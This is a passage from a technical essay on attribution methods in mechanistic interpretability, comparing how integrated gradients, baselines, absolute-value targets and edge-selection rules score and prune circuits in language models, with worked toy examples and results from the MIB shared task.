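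Keeping only nodes with a total effect on the output avoids that mistake but can leave some of the graph's nodes unexplained. The circuit that Marks and colleagues found for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included an attention feature that promotes the next item but has no incoming edges. Mueller reran their method with this feature's activation as the target in place of the logit difference. The new graph traced the feature back to detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers and rising sequences. It also contained features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model continues a list. This is a single case that Mueller annotated by hand, but it shows that total effects can leave out intermediate steps, while direct effects on every node can bring in steps with little bearing on the behaviour.

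### Whether a bias is a cause

Gradient times activation needs no contrast input, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that it implicitly compares the activation with zero. In the first network it gives $s$ a score of 4, although $y$ is only 1. The scores add up to $y$ only if the bias of −1 inside $h$ is a node too:

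$$\underbrace{-2}_{s,\ \text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{6}_{s,\ \text{through } h} \;\underbrace{-\,3}_{\text{bias}} \;=\; 1.$$

The 4 would be the effect of deleting $s$ if the line $y = 2s - 3$ continued down to $s = 0$, where $y$ would be −3. The real network does not output −3 there because $h$ cannot be negative.

With a bias node, the sum is always right, but the individual scores jump at the threshold. At $s = 0.99$, the source gets −0.99 and the bias gets 0. At $s = 1.01$, the source gets 2.02 and the bias gets −3, although $y$ has risen by only 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same jump in a single ReLU with a bias of −10.

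Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each node with its value on a reference input and replaces the slope with the change in the node's output divided by the change in its input. As $s$ goes from 0 to 2, $h$ goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5. The source gets $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$ through $h$ and −2 directly, a total of 1, with nothing left for the bias. The score also changes smoothly across the threshold. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object that such ratios don't obey the ordinary chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

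The integrated gradients score of $s$ also depends on a convention, the choice of baseline for the bias. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in favour of the method, raises the question of whether a bias treated as an activation should also have a baseline of zero. In this network, the answer changes the score of $s$ by a factor of four. Suppose the bias is a source $u$ with the value 1, so that $h = \text{ReLU}(s - u)$. If $u$ stays at 1 while $s$ rises from 0 to 2, the score of $s$ is 1. If $u$ rises from 0 to 1 at the same time, $s - u$ is positive all along the path, so the ReLU stays active and the scores are 4 for $s$ and −3 for $u$. Both results satisfy completeness, because the scores sum to the change in the output, which is 1 in each case.

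A bias node makes sense if the aim is to explain the whole value of the output, including the thresholds that reduce it. If the aim is to explain why the output differs between two inputs, the bias should stay fixed, since it is the same for both.

### Two sources, either of which is enough

The second network, which Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation, is

$$y = \min(1,\, a + b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

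Deleting either source leaves $y$ at 1, and both gradients are zero, so single removals and gradients both imply that neither source matters. Starting from $a = b = 0$, restoring either one raises $y$ to 1. The gradient at that point correctly predicts both effects, but they add up to 2, while restoring both sources raises $y$ by only 1. Integrated gradients from zero give each source 0.5, because both slopes are 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest.

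Philosophers call this overdetermination. In another of Mueller's examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In a related case, preemption, the second cause acts only if the first is missing, as when later layers compensate for a removed attention layer. Researchers can find a preempted cause by removing the first one and testing again. With overdetermination, neither cause shows up in the first round of tests, so researchers have no obvious place to begin.

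It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can be detected. Edin and colleagues have since found attention scores that compensate for one another in every input they examined, but this redundancy is inside a single softmax.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for redundant edges in GPT-2 Small. They call a node an AND gate if it needs all its sources, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER if the contributions add up. To sort the edges, they build one circuit by copying contrast activations into the clean run and another by copying clean activations into the contrast run. Edges found only in the first circuit count as AND, edges found only in the second as OR,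 and edges found in both as ADDER.

Chen and colleagues then removed one or two edges leading into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is almost guaranteed because edges are labelled OR partly for that reason. The AND result is better evidence because the labelling doesn't require it. The labels also depend on how many edges each circuit keeps. If one circuit is much larger, some of its ADDER edges will be missing from the other and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving both circuits about the same number of edges.

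Adding the second circuit seems to recover edges that the usual procedure misses. Chen and colleagues found that removing a circuit hurt the model's performance more when they had built the circuit from both kinds of swap than from contrast-into-clean swaps alone, even with the same number of edges. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the behaviour on their own, which is expected if one edge from each redundant group is enough to reproduce it.

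A search that removes edges one at a time keeps exactly one edge of such a group. In the second network, it discards whichever of $a$ and $b$ it tests first and then has to keep the other. A joint-removal test also has to keep one of them, as with the earlier output $a + b - ab$, if each source is either fully kept or fully removable.

The importance values in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* can also be fractional, which allows another solution. If $a$ and $b$ were subcomponents with an importance of 0.5 each, every permitted mask would leave at least half of both, so $a + b$ would never fall below 1. The minimality penalty in the training loss raises each importance value to a power $p$ and sums the results. When $p = 1$, the penalty is the same for one whole source as for two halves. Keeping one source gives the lower penalty when $p$ is smaller, and splitting the importance does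 when $p$ is larger. Whether a redundant pair appears as one cause or two can therefore depend on the choice of $p$.

There is also no unique way to divide credit when both sources are needed. For the output $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients give all the credit to $a$, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of adding the sources, gives each one half. Deleting either source takes the output from 1 to 0, so single removals would give each a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their preference for integrated gradients over Shapley–Shubik here is somewhat subjective.

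General principles don't settle this choice either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. Its proofs add conditions, including that no source may get a negative score if moving the sources from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the target.

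### The choice of baseline

Even an exact measurement of the source's effect depends on the baseline the researcher chooses, which can change the effect's sign as well as its size. In the first network, $y$ rises by 1 when $s$ moves to 2 from a baseline of 0, rises by 2 from a baseline of 1, doesn't change from −1, and falls by 1 from −2. Sundararajan and colleagues see the baseline as the absence of the cause and recommend one for which the output is close to zero. In this network, that recommendation doesn't decide between baselines of 0 and 1.5.

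Zero often seems to mean that a feature is absent, but it may be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor substitute for a missing measurement. With a baseline of zero, a patient whose blood sugar was actually zero would also get a score of zero for it, because the input would not differ from the baseline. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a black baseline never highlight the black parts of a killer whale in an image. Mueller considers zero hard to justify for most internal nodes but makes an exception for the features of sparse autoencoders, whose normal value is zero.

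A different weakness of the mean is that it may be a value $s$ never takes. Suppose $s$ is 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half. The mean is 1, where $y = -1$, so the effect of $s = 2$ relative to the mean is 2. If we compare $s = 2$ with each value that occurs, 0 and 2, the effects are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Mueller repeats a similar example from Nanda, in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle and their mean is at the centre, where no activations lie.

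Averaging the scores over many real baselines avoids impossible values, but the researcher must choose a distribution to draw them from. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a further choice between replacing a missing input regardless of the others and replacing it only with values that are plausible given the others. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent. Suppose an output copies $b$ and ignores $a$, but $a$ and $b$ are equal in all the data. Replacing $a$ alone changes nothing, while the second approach gives $a$ some credit because it predicts $b$. Independent replacement is better for finding out what the network computes, and researchers can set any internal node as they like. However, they may test combinations, such as $a = 0$ with $b = 1$, that never occur in practice.

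A contrast prompt is the most specific baseline. It suits researchers who can already answer the question Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Any node with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

### Which question each choice fits

Sarpong and Commey surveyed methods for scoring inputs and concluded that every method relies on assumptions. They ask researchers to report the choices they make. The same applies to scores inside a network. The table compares $s$ in the first network with $a$ in the second, using a contrast or baseline of zero throughout.

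| Research question | Suitable measure | $s$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if we change this node and let the rest of the network respond? | Swap in the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Is this node enough to bring the behaviour back? | Swap in the contrast run | 1 | 1 |
| What does this node itself add to the next step? | Direct effect | −2 | 0 |
| What will a very small adjustment do? | Gradient at the clean point, per unit | 2 | 0 |
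| How can we divide the whole change among the sources? | Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 |
| What can we remove without changing the output? | Joint and partial removal | keep | keep $a$ or $b$ |

Running the model can settle whether the total effect of $s$ is 4 or 1, because 4 is an incorrect prediction of that effect. Real interventions produce both 1 and −2 as the contribution of $s$, so running the model can't determine which to use. The choice of convention matters when someone acts on the scores. For example, pruning every source with a single-removal score of zero from the second network would remove both $a$ and $b$, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.

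## Taking the absolute value of the target

Researchers add up edge scores over many inputs to find which connections matter across a whole body of text. Signed scores can cancel in this sum. If a source raises its target by 5 on one input and lowers it by 5 on another, the scores add up to zero, and the summary shows no edge even though the source had a large effect both times.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* offers a variant that takes gradients of the absolute value of the target's activation instead of the activation itself. This variant keeps edges like this one but cancels some that the ordinary sum would keep.

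### Adding up edge scores over a dataset

On a single prompt, the score of an edge is gradient times activation, multiplied by the source's causal importance $g$. The dataset score adds these up over the training data:

$$A(c' \to c) = \sum_{b}\sum_{t',\,t} \frac{\partial a_{b,t,c}}{\partial a_{b,t',c'}}\; a_{b,t',c'}\; g_{b,t',c'}.$$

Here $b$ runs over text sequences, $t'$ over source positions and $t$ over target positions. For most edges the positions are the same, because most weight matrices handle each position separately. The exceptions are edges from key and value subcomponents to the attention output, where the source can be at any position up to the target's.

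A source that is often important would get a large sum just for that reason, and a target with large activations would have large incoming edges. The researchers therefore divide by the source's total causal importance and by the target's root-mean-square activation:

$$\hat{A}(c' \to c) = \frac{A(c' \to c)}{\Big(\sum_{b,t'} g_{b,t',c'}\Big)\,\text{RMS}(a_c)}.$$

Suppose a source has an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens and 0 on all others. If its scores for a target sum to 2,000, it contributes an average of 2 per occurrence. If the target's root-mean-square activation is 4, dividing by it gives a normalised score of 0.5.

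This does not mean that the source supplies half of the target, because the root mean square covers all tokens, including those on which the target is inactive. A target that equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a root-mean-square activation of 1, so a source that supplies all 10 scores 10. If the target equalled 10 on every token, such a source would score 1. Targets that are rarely active therefore tend to have larger incoming edges.

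Attention edges can also be large because the first divisor counts each occurrence of the source only once, no matter how many later positions attend to it. A value subcomponent that contributes 0.1 to the target at each of 50 later positions contributes 5 per occurrence.

Neither divisor helps with cancellation, since a sum of zero stays zero after division.

### What the absolute value does

The derivative of $|a|$ is 1 when $a$ is positive and −1 when $a$ is negative. By the chain rule, replacing the target with its absolute value gives

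$$A_{\text{abs}}(c' \to c) = \sum_{b}\sum_{t',\,t} \text{sign}(a_{b,t,c})\,\frac{\partial a_{b,t,c}}{\partial a_{b,t',c'}}\; a_{b,t',c'}\; g_{b,t',c'}.$$

The variant adds up the same contributions as before, but reverses the sign when the target is negative. A term is positive if the source pushes the target away from zero, and negative if it pushes the target towards zero.

The variant ignores only the sign of the target. Influences that push the target away from zero still cancel those that push it towards zero, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is misleading when it describes the variant as capturing "the total magnitude of influence irrespective of sign".

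The table shows an example with three sources and two inputs. Each source has a causal importance of 1, and on each input the contributions add up to the target.

| Source | Input A | Input B | Signed sum | Absolute-target sum | Sum of absolute contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **−4** | **0** | **8** | **14** |

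If we keep only the edge with the highest score, the signed sum selects Q and the other two rules select P. If we rank by magnitude and keep every edge with a nonzero score, the signed sum keeps Q and R, the absolute-target sum keeps P and R, and the sum of absolute contributions keeps all three.

The signed sum leaves out P, which determines the target's sign on both inputs. The absolute-target sum leaves out Q, which raises the target by 1 on both inputs. This moves the target away from zero on input A and towards zero on input B, so the two terms cancel. Taking the absolute value therefore suits sources whose effect changes sign with the target, but it is a bad way to find sources with a constant effect on a target that changes sign.

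The absolute-target sums add up to 8, the sum of the target's absolute values on the two inputs. The signed sums add up to 0, the sum of its signed values. The absolute contributions add up to 14, which does not correspond to any property of the target.

### Combining the two scores

The signed and absolute-target scores are more informative together. Let $C_+$ be the sum of a source's contributions on inputs where the target is positive, and $C_-$ the sum where it is negative. Then

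$$A = C_+ + C_-, \qquad A_{\text{abs}} = C_+ - C_-,$$

so a researcher who has both scores can recover both sums:

$$C_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A_{\text{abs}}), \qquad C_- = \tfrac{1}{2}(A - A_{\text{abs}}).$$

This gives 5 and −5 for P, 1 and 1 for Q, and −2 and 0 for R. The larger of $|A|$ and $|A_{\text{abs}}|$ equals $|C_+| + |C_-|$, so ranking edges by the larger one would keep both P and Q. The same normalisation works for both scores, because a target and its absolute value have the same root mean square.

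Contributions can still cancel across inputs where the target has the same sign. Suppose a source contributes 3 on one input and −3 on another, and other sources keep the target at 4 both times. The source's contributions sum to zero with or without the absolute value of the target, although their absolute values sum to 6.

Summing absolute contributions would avoid this but takes more computation for attention edges. One backward pass from the sum of a target's absolute values over all positions gives the absolute-target scores for the whole sequence, but the gradient at each source position combines the effects on all later target positions. Separating these effects takes one backward pass per target position, or 512 for a sequence that fills the context of the paper's model.

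These results follow from the definition and the chain rule, so they hold in any network. How often each kind of cancellation occurs in a real model has to be measured. The appendix section that defines the variant doesn't report this or compare the graphs that the two scores produce. The paper's case studies explain single prompts and trace the largest positive signed edges back from the predicted token. A useful comparison would rank the dataset edges by each score, remove the highest-ranked sources, and measure how much the targets change.

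### When contributions change sign

Taking the absolute value of the target can make contributions cancel on some kinds of edge where they would not cancel in the signed sum. The edges into the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix are nearly linear, so a contribution along them changes sign only if the source's activation does. If that activation is always positive, the contributions cannot cancel in the signed sum, but they can cancel in the absolute-target sum if other sources change the sign of the target.

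The slope can also change sign along edges that pass through MLP neurons or an attention pattern. Suppose a source feeds two neurons, and the target adds the output of the first and subtracts the output of the second. The source raises the target when only the first neuron is active and lowers it when only the second is active, even if the source's activation never changes. The variant prevents cancellation here only if the target changes sign at the same time as the slope.

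Taking the absolute value of the target doesn't prevent some contributions from cancelling within a single input. Attention subcomponents in the paper's decomposition usually have weights in several heads, so one edge from a value subcomponent to an output subcomponent can combine several routes. If one head contributes 3 and another contributes −3, the derivative is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the target's sign, 1 or −1.

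### Errors near zero

Even in a linear network, the absolute-target score can differ from how much deleting a source changes the target's size, because the absolute value is nonlinear. On input A, deleting P changes the target from 4 to −1, so its size falls by 3, not 5. On input B, deleting P changes the target from −4 to 1, and its size again falls by 3. The two decreases add up to 6, but P's score is 10. The score is too high whenever deleting the source would take the target past zero.

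The scores also jump when the target crosses zero. If contributions of 5 and −4.9 give a target of 0.1, the absolute-target scores are 5 and −4.9. If the first contribution falls to 4.8, the target becomes −0.1 and the scores become −4.8 and 4.9. In a dataset with many targets close to zero, small fluctuations can therefore have a large effect on the sum. Causal importance does not filter out these cases, since it does not depend on the size of the target.

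### Targets whose sign is arbitrary

The best argument for the variant comes from the way parameter decomposition defines a subcomponent. Reversing both its output direction $U$ and its input direction $V$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged:

$$(-U)(-V)^{\top} = UV^{\top}.$$

But the subcomponent's activation, $V^{\top}\varphi$, changes sign. Training could have produced either version, so the overall sign of a subcomponent's activations has no meaning.

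Reversing a target's sign in this way reverses the signed scores of all its incoming edges. The absolute-target scores stay the same, because the target's derivative and its sign both reverse. (Reversing a source affects neither score, since its activation and the derivative with respect to it both change sign.) So for parameter subcomponents, the sign of a score has a fixed meaning only when the score uses the target's absolute value.

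A subcomponent's activation can be negative where the subcomponent is important, as an editing experiment in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows. In the third MLP layer, the researchers found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". To make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, they replaced the subcomponent's output direction with one that promotes the letter "o". They had to reverse the new direction because the negative activation would otherwise have made "o" less likely.

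Sources that make this subcomponent respond more strongly push its activation further below zero, so their signed scores are negative. Sources that weaken the response get positive scores, which would mislead anyone who followed positive edges back from the subcomponent. Taking the absolute value of the target flips these signs, so the positive edges come from the sources that strengthen the response.

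If a target is always negative where it matters, reversing its direction once has the same effect as taking its absolute value. The researchers make a similar correction when they measure how strongly query and key subcomponents interact, multiplying each subcomponent's contribution by the sign of its average activation on the tokens where it is causally important. This makes signs easier to compare between subcomponents, but it cannot prevent cancellation when a subcomponent is positive on some inputs and negative on others.

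### Targets with two roles

The overall sign of a subcomponent is arbitrary, but the difference between its positive and negative activations can be meaningful. For example, one value subcomponent in the second attention layer has the label "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". A language model wrote this label from a sample of the subcomponent's activations, so it is a hypothesis about the subcomponent's role.

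Suppose one source contributes 3 to this subcomponent on function words, and another contributes −3 on content words. Their signed scores are 3 and −3. Their absolute-target scores are both 3, which correctly shows that each source strengthens the subcomponent's response, but not that the responses are opposite in sign.

This loss of information is more serious when a subcomponent's two signs belong to unrelated computations. The researchers saw evidence of such subcomponents in some of their decompositions, and they added a training penalty to encourage the splitting of subcomponents with several roles. If a combined subcomponent remains, a graph of absolute-target scores can show a path that no input would use, from a source that matters only when the subcomponent is positive to a later node that matters only when it is negative. Calculating $C_+$ and $C_-$ separately keeps the two roles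 apart.

### Single inputs, features and logits

On one input, a target at a given position has only one sign, so taking its absolute value either leaves all its incoming scores unchanged or flips the sign of every one. A ranking by magnitude stays the same, but a ranking from most positive to most negative reverses if the target is negative. On input B, Q ranks first by signed score with 1 and P ranks last with −5, even though P makes the target negative. With the absolute value of the target, P ranks first with 5 and Q ranks last with −1.

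Taking the absolute value of the target makes no difference for features that are never negative, such as those of a ReLU transcoder. It also makes no difference in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which include only active features, whose preactivations are positive. The choice would matter for explaining why a feature is inactive. If the feature's preactivation is −3, the sources that suppress it get negative scores with the signed target but positive scores with the absolute value.

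The absolute value of a logit is a poor target. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sign of a single logit has no meaning. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and a source contributes 3 to the first. Subtracting 5 from both logits gives −3 and −4. The source's signed score is still 3, but its absolute-target score changes from 3 to −3.

A logit difference avoids this problem because the constant cancels, but taking its absolute value causes another. For example, the metric might be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on every prompt in a set of indirect-object prompts where each name is correct half of the time. A head that promotes the correct name might contribute 2 when "Mary" is correct and −2 when "John" is, so its signed scores cancel. With the absolute value, the head gets a positive score on every prompt the model answers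 correctly. But when the model answers wrongly, the head gets a negative score and the nodes responsible for the mistake get positive ones. Subtracting the incorrect name's logit from the correct name's logit on each prompt avoids both problems.

### Shares along a path

Dividing an absolute-target score by the size of the target gives the fraction of the target that the source supplies. If $C$ is the source's contribution and $a$ is the target, then

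$$\frac{\text{sign}(a)\,C}{|a|} = \frac{C}{a}.$$

P's share is $5/4 = 1.25$ on input A and $-5/{-4} = 1.25$ on input B, so it plays the same role both times. Q's share is 0.25 on input A and −0.25 on input B. The basic rule of relevance propagation divides credit in these same proportions.

Shares have the advantage that they multiply along a path. Let $h$ be the target in the example, and suppose that on input A it contributes 3 to a later node $u$, which equals 6. The share of $h$ in $u$ is 0.5, so the path from P through $h$ supplies $1.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$ of $u$, or 3.75. In general, for a source with activation $s$,

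$$\frac{s\,\dfrac{\partial h}{\partial s}}{h}\cdot\frac{h\,\dfrac{\partial u}{\partial h}}{u} = \frac{s\,\dfrac{\partial h}{\partial s}\,\dfrac{\partial u}{\partial h}}{u}.$$

The right-hand side is gradient times activation for the whole path, divided by $u$. Multiplying the two scores without dividing them first would give $5 \times 3 = 15$, which is too large by a factor of $h = 4$.

Shares can be extreme when large contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 to a target of 0.1 have shares of 50 and −49. Over a dataset, we can reduce the influence of such inputs by dividing the absolute-target sum by the sum of the target's absolute values. This gives an average share weighted by the target's absolute value. In the example with P, Q and R, the average shares are 1.25, 0 and −0.25, which add up to 1.

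These averages no longer multiply along a path. Suppose $s$ supplies all of $h$ on one input and none of it on another, while $h$ supplies none of $u$ on the first input and all of it on the second. If $h$ and $u$ have the same size on both inputs, each edge has an average share of 0.5. The product of these averages is 0.25, but the path from $s$ through $h$ contributes nothing to $u$ on either input. To get the correct value of 0, a researcher has to multiply the shares on each input before averaging.

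## Signs in the choice of nodes, edges and paths

Signed scores can cancel within a single input as well as across a dataset. A full attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers keep a small part of it. Most of their rules for choosing that part ignore signs.

### Ranking edges

If a target has three incoming edges that score +10, −10 and +1, its value is 1. The table shows which of these edges each rule keeps and what the target's value would be if the other contributions were zero.

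| Rule | Edges kept | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest absolute scores | +10, −10 | 0 |
| Two highest signed scores | +10, +1 | 11 |
| Absolute score above 5 | +10, −10 | 0 |
| Absolute score above 0.5 | All three | 1 |

The smallest graph that reproduces the target has only the +1 edge, and none of these rules finds it. A ranking scores each edge separately, but whether a set of edges gives the right value depends on how they combine.

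The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks edges by signed score for the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher for circuits that do the task better. It ranks them by absolute score for the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lower for circuits closer to the full model. In the example, a target of 11 would look excellent by CPR and very poor by CMD.

A plain ranking can also produce a disconnected graph. Suppose the edges from the input to $a$ and $b$ score 1 and 6, and the edges from $a$ and $b$ to the output score 5 and 4. With a budget of two edges, a plain ranking selects the edges scoring 6 and 5, which do not form a path. The greedy search of Hanna and colleagues starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a node already in the graph. It selects the edges scoring 5 and 4, neither of which connects to the input. The best choice is the path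 through $b$, with a total score of 10.

Signs also matter when researchers turn edge scores into node scores. In edge attribution patching, the signed scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to the node's attribution patching score, because the gradient at the node is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. A node with outgoing edges scored +10 and −10 therefore has a score of 0, so patching it is predicted to have no net effect. The absolute scores add up to 20 because the node's connections are strong.

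### The shared task on edge selection

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether better edge selection alone could improve circuits. For their entry in a competition based on the benchmark, they kept the edge scores from EAP-IG and changed only how they chose edges.

They began by checking whether the signs were stable. Across ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, as did 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. (These figures leave out edges with an average score of almost zero.) To filter out such edges, Nikankin and colleagues drew $\tau = 10$ new datasets from the training data with replacement, scored every edge on each, and calculated the interval

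$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. They kept an edge if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero.

This filter is less strict than one based on a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation across resampled datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. An unstable sign may not be noise, since an edge may help on some prompts and hurt on others.

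A second change sets a minimum share of positive edges. With a budget of $k$ edges and a ratio of 0.6, the method first takes the $0.6k$ edges with the highest signed scores, then fills the remaining places by absolute score. This limits how many negative edges the ranking by absolute score can add.

The third change replaces the greedy search with an integer linear programme. If $x_e$ is 1 for a selected edge and 0 otherwise, and $a(e)$ is the edge's score, the programme solves

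$$\max \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k.$$

Further constraints require every node in the circuit, except the input and output, to have at least one selected incoming edge and one selected outgoing edge. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the programme would find the path worth 10.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the integer programme with the positive-edge ratio for CMD and with the sign filter for CPR. The table gives their results on the public test sets.

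| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

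Each combination improved four of the six results, mostly by very little. The validation results are more informative because they show the effect of each change separately. On its own, the sign filter raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. Edges with consistent signs therefore seem useful for building a circuit that performs well, but discarding the others can make the circuit behave less like the model.

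The case for using the positive-edge ratio is weaker. Adding it to the greedy search improved CMD in three of six cases. Its best setting changed nothing in four of the six when added to the integer programme.

The integer programme found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues blame the gap between estimated and true importance. The total also counts some effects twice. The score of an edge in EAP-IG includes everything downstream of its target, so a chain of two edges with a single effect of 5 can add 10 to the total. Even if the score of every edge were perfect, their sum would not measure the whole circuit.

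Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe this entry's CMD scores as especially strong. Arad and Belinkov also worked on the entry. With CMD scores rounded to two decimal places, the entry beat standard EAP-IG in three of nine comparisons on the private test sets, tied in three and lost in three. All three wins were by 0.01, while one of the losses, for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, was 0.45 against 0.14. The entry's CPR was higher in seven of the nine comparisons.

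Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model, but the validation results for the sign filter mostly indicate the opposite.

### Pruning by absolute influence

Edges that score well on their own may still have little to do with the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune their transcoder graphs by each node's influence on the logits through paths of every length. They take the absolute value of each edge score $A_{s \to t}$ and divide it by the sum of the absolute scores entering the same target:

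$$N_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

The incoming edges of every target now sum to 1. Multiplying the matrix $N$ by itself gives the total weight of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, the third power gives the three-step paths, and so on. Because the graph has no loops, the series ends, and its sum is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for each logit, weighted by the probability $p_\ell$ of that logit's token:

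$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, B_{\ell s}.$$

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at a logit chosen at random according to its probability, and at each step it follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's normalised weight.

Anyone implementing the method from the paper's pseudocode needs to transpose $B$ before multiplying it by the logit probabilities. Without this step, the product measures the influence of the logits on the other nodes, which is always zero.

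Pruning then has two stages. The method sorts the nodes by influence and keeps those at the top that together account for about 80% of the total. In the smaller graph, it normalises the edges again and recalculates the influence of every node. It scores each edge as

$$N_{ts} \times \text{influence}(t),$$

using the token's probability instead of the influence when the target is a logit, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of the total. A node's influence equals the sum of these scores over its outgoing edges, so the method turns edge scores into node scores by adding absolute values.

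Together, the two stages typically reduce the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary. Every node on a path receives credit for the whole path, so a long chain adds more to the total influence than a short one with the same effect, and the 80% is therefore not a share of the output.

For long prompts, researchers can use the same measure to choose which parts of the graph to calculate. An adaptive version starts from the logits and repeatedly traces back from the most influential nodes found so far, so it may never calculate the inputs of a node with low influence.

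### When opposed edges cancel

In the example with edges of +10, −10 and +1, suppose the target is the only output and has a weight of 1. The normalised weights are 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048, so the two opposed edges have 95% of the influence. The smallest set of sources that reaches 80% includes the sources of these two edges and leaves out the third. The edges that are kept add up to 0, although the target's value is 1.

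The printed rule for nodes is stricter. It keeps a node only if the running total does not exceed the threshold, so it would keep just one of the opposed sources, and the graph would have a single edge of +10 or −10. In a graph with thousands of nodes, keeping or dropping one node at the cutoff rarely matters.

Keeping the opposed edges is right if their sources can change separately. Removing the positive source alone lowers the target to −9, and removing the negative one alone raises it to 11, while removing the third changes it by only 1. A graph without the opposed edges would hide the target's heavy dependence on both a strong excitatory source and the inhibitory source that balances it.

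The ranking is misleading if the two sources always change together. Removing both leaves the target at 1, so the third source accounts for its whole value. Suppose the opposed sources are $g$ and $h$, which both copy an earlier node $r$:

$$g = 10r, \qquad h = 10r, \qquad t = g - h + c, \qquad r = c = 1.$$

The table compares three ways of scoring each node. A path product is the contribution that one path carries to $t$.

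| Node | Sum of path products | Sum of absolute path products | Normalised influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.952 |
| $g$ | 10 | 10 | 0.476 |
| $h$ | −10 | 10 | 0.476 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0.048 |

The node $r$ has the most influence, but changing it has no effect on $t$. This can happen because taking absolute values before adding the paths generally gives a different result from taking them afterwards:

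$$\Big|\sum_{P} w(P)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{P} |w(P)|,$$

where $w(P)$ is the product for path $P$. The two sides are equal only if all the nonzero products have the same sign.

The absolute value of the sum is not always a better rule for building a graph, because it would drop $r$ but keep $g$ and $h$, leaving two strong nodes with no explanation of what activates them. The sum of absolute products keeps the connections but exaggerates their importance for the output. Dropping all three nodes would be the simplest way to explain $t$ if there is no need to predict what happens when $g$ or $h$ changes alone.

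The replacement score measures how much of a graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. It has the same weakness because it also uses absolute weights. If $r$ were a token embedding and $c$ an error node, the score would be 0.952, even though the whole net value of $t$ would come from the error node.

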